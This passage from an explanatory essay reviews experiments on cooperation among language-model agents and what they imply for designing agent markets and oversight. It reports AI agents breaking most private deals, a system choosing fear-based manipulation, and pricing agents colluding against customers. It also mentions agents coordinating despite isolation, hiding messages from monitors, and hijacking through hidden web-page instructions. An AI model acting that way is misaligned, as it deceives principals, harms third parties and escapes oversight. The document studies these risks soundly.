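The groups of Qwen copies show how copies can fail together. The agents usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds, and then almost all of them contributed nothing in the last. These groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games, although every group would have reached it if each agent had repeated its ninth-round move.

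One such agent can also make a group of more reliable agents fail. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of only Gemini agents reached it in every game.

Huynh and colleagues used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. Suppose five agents contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18, so the group misses the target by 2. At 90 per cent risk, the sixth agent has an expected payoff of 2.2, compared with 2 for each of the others, though all six would have kept 20 if it had also contributed 20. When the population is a single group, the agent that caused the failure is therefore the highest earner.

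In a larger population, agents in successful groups earn 20, so causing a failure no longer looks profitable. At moderate and high risk, selection favoured Qwen in a population of six and Gemini in a population of 30. With six agents and 90 per cent risk, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model chosen at random. An operator who compares agents only within one team could therefore spread the behaviour that makes the team fail.

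The result for the larger population did not hold under weak selection or for some choices of candidates. The agents never copied one another, so the result was calculated from their payoffs rather than observed in evolving agents.

### Networks and reputations

Researchers have tested Nowak's other mechanisms less with machine agents. Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, compared repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas on fixed networks and in well-mixed populations. People tend to cooperate more on fixed networks, but the study found that these networks do not stabilise cooperation among language models. This isn't surprising if the agents don't copy successful neighbours, since in the theory clusters of cooperators form through copying. But people don't seem to copy successful neighbours either, so a lack of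 copying can't fully explain why language models differ from people.

Indirect reciprocity depends on how observers judge players as well as on how players behave. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to judge more than 40,000 fictitious decisions in social dilemmas. In an earlier version of the study, Pires and colleagues (2025) reported that models largely agreed about people who helped someone with a good reputation. The models disagreed about people who helped someone with a bad reputation, and even the same model's judgements varied.

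This disagreement matters because indirect reciprocity depends on how observers judge an agent's treatment of defectors. In an evolutionary model, Pires and colleagues found that differences between the language models' judgements could greatly affect how common cooperation became. If agents rely on different language models to judge others, they may therefore divide into groups that distrust one another, as human observers can.

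### Agents that can punish one another

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose a community and contributed up to 20 tokens to its pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared among that community's members. In the community with sanctions, agents enforced cooperation themselves, without a central authority. Each could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three.

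Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. The human figures come from the earlier experiment:

| Players | Average contribution | Choices of the community with sanctions | Players contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final periods | — |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% |
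| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 28% | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 48% | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium setting (reasoning) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting (reasoning) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% |

The reasoning models cooperated less on average, but more reasoning didn't always lead to less cooperation. The average contribution from o3-mini rose from 9.3 on its low reasoning setting to 12.6 on its high one. Results on the high setting also varied widely between runs, and average earnings were 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 each player would have earned if nobody had contributed.

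The models that cooperated most also enforced cooperation differently from people. Human participants punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama punished 0.06 times and GPT-4o hardly at all. Actual punishment therefore contributed little to these models' cooperation, although the threat of it may have mattered. None of the agents in their groups counted as a free-rider, so the results don't show how these models would respond to a persistent defector.

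### Managers and elections

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues gave one agent authority over the others in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026). Groups of five played 20 rounds of a public goods game, again with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In some versions, a manager could see every contribution and spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent changed the target's earnings by three. In some groups, the agents elected the manager every five rounds.

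A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains 13.6. The manager can take away 30 tokens in total, which is enough to deter two defectors. If all four workers defect, the fine is only 7.5 each, which is less than they gain by defecting. Rewards can solve this problem, because a lone contributor can receive up to 30 tokens. The manager pays to impose fines and give rewards, but earns an extra 6.4 tokens per round from each defector who starts to contribute in full, so enforcing cooperation can be in its interest.

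Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok 3 contributed something in 16 per cent of cases without a manager and in all cases with one. But agents in the managed groups could also send messages, and messages alone raised Grok 3's rate to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager or messages, but did so in 62 per cent of cases with messages alone and in 56 to 76 per cent with both.

Groups of five different models provide a better test, because their agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one mixture without it. In the unmanaged groups with both Qwen and Grok, these two models' contributions drifted towards zero. The manager therefore seems to have helped most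 where several agents were inclined to defect.

These rates count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100 per cent in one condition while contributing only half of its tokens. They are also imprecise, because each condition had only five trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of cases in one set of games without a manager or messages, and in 55.5 per cent in another.

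Elections rarely changed the manager. Groups of copies kept their first elected manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of democratic control, but a group already cooperating almost fully has little reason to replace its manager. A fairer test would give the agents a manager who performs badly.

Their evidence that authority attracts private bargaining is clearer. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok offered private deals only when managers received a salary of 5 tokens per round. Claude and Qwen made such offers even without the salary and made more once it was introduced, while GPT-4o made none. Agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace.

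### Prompts, recall and newer models

Pal and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt led Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to defect almost constantly. An instruction to exploit the other agent made all five models do so. Cooperation under a neutral prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict how an agent will act once a principal tells it to pursue a profit.

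A stated goal doesn't always have the same effect. Payne and Alloui-Cros also told their agents to maximise their score, but they still cooperated in most moves when w was high. One difference is that their prompts gave the probability that the match would end, which may have made the value of future cooperation clearer.

Language models may also recall the Prisoner's Dilemma from their training texts. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that varying the length of matches makes recall less useful. But textbooks explain that a shorter future favours defection, so a model could recall that too. Pal and colleagues avoided the usual names for the moves, but kept Axelrod's familiar payoffs.

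Zúñiga Bolívar's results allow a more direct check, because one style of prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. With this prompt style, aggressive takeovers in the evenly divided population without mistakes became more common for all four models, rising from 2 to 24 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2 to 12 per cent with GPT-5.4 Mini. This suggests that some of the cooperative advantage depends on recognising the game, although this prompt style also required translating the strategies back into moves, which may have affected the result.

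Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models respond to the general type of game instead of working out what to do in each round. He gave the Qwen 2.5 family a public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had used with people. Human contributions declined over the ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round even when the prompt clearly identified it.

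These were older models with at most 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The pattern also isn't universal. Teo describes *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) as a comparison of 25 models in 38 games, in which the models did switch to defection in the last round. Cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48 across the models.

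More recent models may also be less cooperative by default. The benchmark paper *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played only once, whether or not they used reasoning. The theory predicts this for self-interested players who won't meet again, so the result doesn't show that the same models would defect in a repeated game. But it does mean we can't safely assume that the generosity of earlier models will persist.

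Differences in cooperation between companies' models vary across studies. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model that Vallinder and Hughes tested, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. The studies used different games, which may explain part of the change.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiments with sanctions lasted only 15 or 20 rounds and did not let successful strategies spread, so they can't show whether enforcement would slowly decay, as it did in the norms game, or whether a punishment fund would survive second-order free-riding. The tournaments do let successful strategies spread, but they have no central authority.

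A decisive experiment would let operators, or a program acting for them, replace an agent's prompt with that of a higher earner, and would occasionally change prompts at random. It would use several current models and describe the donation game in unfamiliar terms. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that 20 per cent of agents start with a prompt to reciprocate and the rest with a prompt to defect. Reciprocity should spread when w is 0.9, because reciprocators then break even at about 6 per cent of the population, and decline when w is 0.5, because they then break even at 50 per cent.

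Agents in a comparison group would copy prompts at random. If reciprocity followed the predicted thresholds only when agents copied high earners, selection would probably be the cause. If the result depended mainly on the model or the wording of the prompt, the evolutionary conditions would be much less useful for predicting how machine agents behave.

The same design could test enforcement in a public goods game by adding a fund that fines defectors. In some populations, the fund would also fine agents that didn't pay into it, which is called second-order punishment. All agents would have the same opportunities to communicate, and many independent populations would run long enough that enforcement could fail. The evolutionary models predict that only the fund with second-order punishment will last. If the other fund lasted just as well because the agents kept paying by default, their training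 would be sustaining enforcement that, in the models, depends on second-order punishment.

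## What the models suggest for designing populations of machine agents

A biologist has to take the conditions for cooperation as given, but someone who sets up a population of machine agents can choose many of them. The main quantities in the models correspond to design decisions:

| Quantity in the models | Design measure | Evidence with machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting the same partner again (w) | Identities that outlast a single task, and memory of past partners | Tests of repeated games; identity systems are mostly proposals |
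| Chance of knowing a partner's reputation (q) | A shared record of past behaviour | Tests in small games, with weak results |
| Number of neighbours (k) | A limit on each agent's partners | Fixed networks did not stabilise cooperation in one experiment |
| Size of a fine and the chance of paying it | Deposits that an enforcer can draw on | Tests of fines in small games; deposits are a proposal |
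| The payoffs themselves | Binding contracts and mediators | Tests in simple games, with strong results |

### An illustrative market

Suppose agents do jobs for one another in an online market, with numbers invented for illustration. Doing a job properly costs an agent 1 and is worth 3 to its partner, so b = 3 and c = 1. Agents seldom meet twice, so the probability of another meeting is low, at w = 0.05. Two partners then have 1.05 dealings on average, far too few for direct reciprocity.

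The market therefore publishes a record of past behaviour, and agents know a partner's reputation 45 per cent of the time. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so a market in which everyone cooperates can resist a few defectors. But it is below 3/5, the level at which selection favours cooperation when it is rare. By Nowak's equations, cooperators do better than defectors only once they make up 61 per cent of the market. So cooperation has a much better chance in a market that begins by admitting only agents with a good record than in one that admits everybody and relies on good behaviour spreading.

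Suppose that 30 per cent of lookups fail because operators have started again under new names. The chance of knowing a reputation falls to 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315, and cooperation is no longer stable, even if everyone starts out cooperating. Cooperation in this market would have remained stable with failures in up to about 26 per cent of lookups.

An enforcer could make up for the lost information by fining defectors. A defector saves 1 each time, so if the enforcer detects a quarter of defections and nothing else deters them, the fine must exceed 4. A fine that large is more than twice what an agent earns when both sides cooperate, so an operator might abandon the agent instead of paying. A deposit solves this problem because the enforcer already holds the money.

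The deposit has to grow with the number of unfinished dealings, though. An agent with a deposit of 4 that defects in ten dealings at once saves 10. The enforcer has a 94 per cent chance of detecting at least one of these defections, but it can't take more than 4. Requiring a deposit of 4 for each unfinished dealing would fix this, but it would tie up ten times as much money.

A weak record still lowers the fine needed to maintain cooperation. Suppose that nearly everyone cooperates, except with known defectors, and that the enforcer doesn't fine agents for such refusals. At q = 0.315 a defector is then only 0.055 ahead, and a fine of just over 0.22 is enough to remove that advantage. Starting cooperation among defectors still takes a fine of more than 4.

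The designer could also limit the number of partners each agent deals with. At w = 0.05, an agent with 100 dealings would have about 95 partners. With fewer than 67, it would average more than 1.5 dealings with each, and direct reciprocity would become stable. With fewer than 40, selection would favour reciprocity even when it is rare. Network reciprocity is harder to achieve, because each agent must have fewer than three neighbours and copy the successful ones. Limiting partners is therefore more promising for raising w than for lowering k.

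### Identities and records

The market failed because operators could discard a bad name. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would make this harder, much as licence plates do for drivers. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. Identity binding would link that copy to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only when somebody has a legitimate claim. Identity binding would also make it harder for one person to pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

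These are proposals, although parts have precedents, such as using one account to log in to many websites. But attackers could use IDs to find valuable targets, and the loss of anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first markets to adopt one would gain little.

Someone also has to vouch for the record's accuracy. Chan and colleagues describe TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than websites without it. Only accurate information counts towards q in Nowak's model, so a certificate like this can be worse than no record.

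*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to its owner without requiring everyone to register. An investigator plants a distinctive marker, called a canary, in content that the agent will read. The company that provides the agent then searches its records for the marker to find the owner. In tests on real agents, markers made of particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Markers based on meaning survived paraphrasing, and agents that filtered them out did their own tasks worse. The method depends on the provider's records, so it offers little help with an agent that somebody runs on their own computer.

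A good record helps only if agents use it well. The benchmark *CoopEval* tested six language models in four social dilemmas. It told the models to maximise their own points, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. In the reputation games, partners changed every round and each agent could see its new partner's last three moves. In theory these conditions were more than enough for cooperation, but the agents achieved only 32 per cent of the possible gain.

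When the record also showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, the figure fell to 23 per cent, although in theory the extra information should have helped agents recognise justified refusals. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. A designer may therefore do better to publish a simple verdict, based on a fixed norm, than a long history that each agent has to interpret.

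The market also needs a policy on strangers. Defectors gain from taking a new name only because cooperators help strangers. Refusing all strangers would remove that gain, but at q = 0.315 cooperators would also turn down more than two-thirds of one another's jobs and earn 0.63 per dealing instead of 2. Requiring a deposit would reduce their earnings less, because they could safely serve any stranger who would lose enough by defecting.

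### Contracts that agents accept

Contracts change the payoffs directly. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, studied them with agents that learned by trial and error from numerical rewards. One agent could propose payments that depended on what each agent did, and the contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. Suppose that two agents in the service market agree that a defector will pay a cooperating partner 1.5:

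| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now gives an agent a higher payoff than defecting, whatever its partner does, and any payment above 1 would have the same effect. Both agents expect a payoff of 2 with the contract and 0 without it, so both have a reason to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a single agent proposes the contract, and contracts can cover every situation, self-interested agents who don't believe empty threats will maximise their total reward. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the example, it could charge its partner 2 for signing, leaving the partner with the zero it would have earned without a contract. The guarantee no longer holds if several agents can propose contracts.

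They tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance lost 100 points each time step and each car lost 1, so the ambulance could give the cars points for letting it through and still benefit. Contracts produced higher total rewards than separate training in every game except the two-agent version of an apple-gathering game, where there were plenty of apples for both agents.

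The software made the payments automatically, so nobody could break a contract. The researchers also wrote the terms, and the agents chose only the size of the payment. In a real market, somebody has to observe what happened and collect the money. Chan and colleagues suggest escrow and smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically. A smart contract can handle a digital payment, but to pay a builder for finishing a wall, it needs a reliable source of information about whether the wall is finished.

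### Mediators and learned incentives

A mediator makes the moves for agents that choose to hand over their decision. With two players, it can cooperate if both have signed up and defect if only one has, so signing up carries no risk of exploitation. Larger groups are harder because an agent may gain more by staying out. Suppose three agents play a public goods game in which contributions double before everyone shares them equally. If two sign up and the mediator contributes for both, the third gains 1.33 by staying out and keeping its unit, compared with 1 for joining.

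Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator to remove this temptation. In theory it should contribute for two members only 75 per cent of the time, which lowers the outsider's expected earnings to 1. The trained mediator settled on 77 per cent. Total rewards, as a share of the maximum, were:

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its members' total | Mediator that also discourages free-riding |
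|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 65% | 89% |
| 10 | 0% | under 1% | 83% |
| 25 | 0% | 1% | 82% |

The simpler mediator failed in the larger groups because few agents signed up. A benevolent authority can therefore fail if it ignores the incentives of those who can refuse to join. Longer commitments also helped in a repeated version with three agents, where the better mediator achieved 48 per cent of the maximum when agents could leave after every step and 99 per cent when they signed up for ten steps at a time.

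This mediator learned an incentive scheme instead of following one that the researchers had written, but it could only vary its own contributions. Ivanov and colleagues described learning both the conditions and the size of payments as an open problem. *CoopEval* took a different route and asked language models to write contracts and mediators themselves, then vote on them. The models achieved these shares of the possible gain from cooperation:

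| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, so weaker models could benefit from a stronger model's contract. The second column comes from a calculation of how the mix of models would change if users moved to those that earned more. In that calculation, repeated games did almost as well as contracts, although they need no enforcer. This supports Axelrod's view that an authority adds little where partners deal with each other often enough.

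The comparison leaves out the resources needed to run each mechanism. The software enforced every contract perfectly and at no charge, but in practice contracts need much more enforcement than repetition does. *CoopEval* also ran each combination of models only three times, so its averages are more reliable than its results for particular pairs.

### Constitutions for groups of agents

A constitution sets common rules for a whole population, unlike a contract, which covers one set of dealings. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that agents on the open internet, however often they interact, don't form a society if they have no shared rules or way to settle disputes. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda, proposes rules that would bind all agents in a building, whoever made them, and would be harder to amend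 than ordinary rules. A simulation of the building would check the agents' joint decisions before any equipment carried them out. This separate checking system would be a central authority in the sense used here.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested written rules on six language-model agents in a small simulated world. Two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, the simulation removed the agent that had contributed least, so an agent could survive by sabotaging the others. A program repeatedly revised the rules and favoured versions that improved a group score, which rewarded output and survival and penalised conflict:

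| Rules | Output | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack opponents and hoard materials | 26% | 0.00 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0.25 |
| Rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the task | 51% | 0.33 |
| Rules found by repeated revision | 91% | 0.56 |

The revised rules did better mainly because they were more specific. For example, agents were to deliver materials at once instead of carrying them around while talking. Agents with the second set of rules had no conflict either, so the experiment shows more about efficient teamwork than about restraining defectors. The rules were only part of each agent's prompt, and nobody penalised an agent for ignoring them. Kumar and colleagues selected rules by how well the whole group did, so an operator who revised a prompt to help a single agent might arrive at very different rules.

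A constitution can also restrict how cooperation is achieved. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026), de Curtò and de Zarzà simulated 80 simple agents on a network and had a language model write campaigns to make them cooperate. They then added manipulative campaigns to the options. A system that selected campaigns only for cooperation chose one based on fear every time, and 87 per cent of agents cooperated. When rules banned fear and misleading claims and limited the agents' exposure, 77 per cent cooperated.

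The researchers preferred the second outcome because the agents kept more autonomy. But their measure of autonomy falls automatically as exposure rises, and the rules directly reduced exposure, so higher autonomy scores were almost certain. The simulation still illustrates a risk for designers, which is that a system with no goal except cooperation has no reason to avoid manipulation.

### Whom to sanction

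A fine changes behaviour only if it affects whoever decides how the agent behaves, usually its operator. Taking the fine from the operator's deposit therefore comes closest to what the models assume. Chan and colleagues point out that agents are not legal entities, so the law also has to hold a person or company responsible. Those responsible could include the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its actions and their employer.

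Sanctions on the agent itself are useful for limiting damage, because a market can suspend an agent, revoke its certificate or reverse its transactions within seconds, long before anyone has found the operator. They do little to deter an operator who can start the same agent again under another name.

The hardest cases involve agents that someone else has hijacked, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page. The operator didn't choose to defect, although a more careful operator might have prevented it. Fining such operators gives them a reason to secure their agents, but fines that careful operators can't avoid weaken the deterrent. If the enforcer in the service market also fined 5 per cent of agents whose operators had done nothing wrong, the fine would have to rise from 4 to 5 to deter defection. Records of which actions a person approved could help to distinguish hijacking from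 deliberate defection.

Operators who can reverse every mistaken transaction have less reason to prevent mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance in which operators bear part of the loss. When a flaw in one model makes thousands of agents defect at once, there is also a good argument for charging the developer, who can fix the flaw for everyone.

### When cooperation is collusion

Measures that help agents keep agreements also help them collude, which means cooperating in ways that harm their principals or third parties. This risk is the main objection to making agents more cooperative. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes collusion, where agents cooperate when people want them to compete, from conflict, where they fail to cooperate when people want them to. The report warns that both problems may get worse as AI systems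 become more capable.

Price-fixing has the structure of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that n sellers share a total profit of 1 per round by all charging a high price. A seller who undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, and a price war then leaves everyone with nothing. Keeping the price high is the better choice if

$$\frac{1}{n(1-w)}\ge 1\quad\text{which means}\quad w\ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

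Sellers can sustain collusion only if w, the probability that they will meet again, is at least 1/2 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Programs that change their prices several times a day meet the same rivals repeatedly, so w is close to 1 and even ten sellers could collude in theory. Lasting identities and small sets of partners make collusion easier, and a public record of prices helps a cartel catch anyone who undercuts it.

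There is evidence that pricing software weakens competition. Hammond and colleagues list the German petrol market as a case of algorithmic collusion. Stephanie Assad and co-authors studied that market and found that, where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had adopted pricing software but not if only one had. Lower costs alone would not easily explain this difference. However, the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

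In simulations by Emilio Calvano and co-authors, pricing programs that learned by trial and error came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to high prices, much as the successful entries in Axelrod's tournaments retaliated and then forgave. Sara Fish and co-authors later found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices, and that small changes to the prompt affected how high those prices were.

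Binding contracts can make collusion more effective. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), three learning agents competed, but only two could sign contracts. Those two eliminated the third and shared the win. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about people less able to use the new tools for cooperation.

Trying to isolate agents does not reliably prevent them from coordinating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Monitoring agents' messages isn't enough either, because Calvano's programs coordinated without exchanging any, and language models may be able to hide messages in ordinary text.

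A better approach is to choose which agents to help cooperate, and on what. In the service market, customers benefit from a record of whether agents did their jobs properly, but not from competing sellers seeing one another's planned prices. An enforcer can likewise collect payments for unfinished work and refuse to enforce a contract that penalises price cuts. This requires somebody to consider the interests of people outside the contract, which the payoffs in these games leave out.

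### Central or distributed oversight

Collusion is one of the strongest arguments for a central overseer. Agents can report a partner who cheats them, but the members of a cartel all profit from it, so they have no reason to report it. Customers may notice that prices are high but not know why. An overseer with records from the whole market is better able to find out.

A central overseer can also detect patterns that aren't visible within a single market. If an agent cheats once in each of 20 markets, it looks almost honest in any one of them. Common standards prevent another kind of failure, in which different groups' rules make sense separately but conflict with each other. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which two driving models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of moving right and the other the Indian convention of moving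 left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

When oversight is distributed among several bodies, the failure of one does less damage, and operators can move elsewhere. If a single body controls identities, records and deposits, whoever corrupts it can exclude an honest agent from every market. A central register of operators would also attract attackers. The people who run a particular market are also more likely than a central overseer to know what a properly finished job looks like.

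Distributed measures are also easier to start. Chan and colleagues note that tools for reviewing and reversing an agent's actions are useful even if few people adopt them, whereas a shared ID is not. Local institutions had the same advantage in the climate model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where a single volunteer could set one up. But if several overseers all rely on the same language model, they may all make the same mistake, so they offer less protection than independent overseers would.

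Under either arrangement, whoever controls the enforcer may have interests of their own. A company that earns money from advertising, for example, might prefer communication standards that make it hard for agents to block advertisements. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes dividing power over agents across the internet among separate institutions. One would make the rules, another would manage the money, and courts would hear agents' appeals against unjust sanctions. This addresses corrupt enforcers more directly than the experiments with contracts and mediators, in which the enforcer was software and bribery did not arise.

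The two kinds of oversight suit different harms. A market can deal with poor work itself, because the customer notices it and has a reason to complain. Price-fixing, fraud spread across many markets, and operators who keep changing names require a body with wider access to records. It must be able to demand information and take deposits, but it doesn't need to judge every job.
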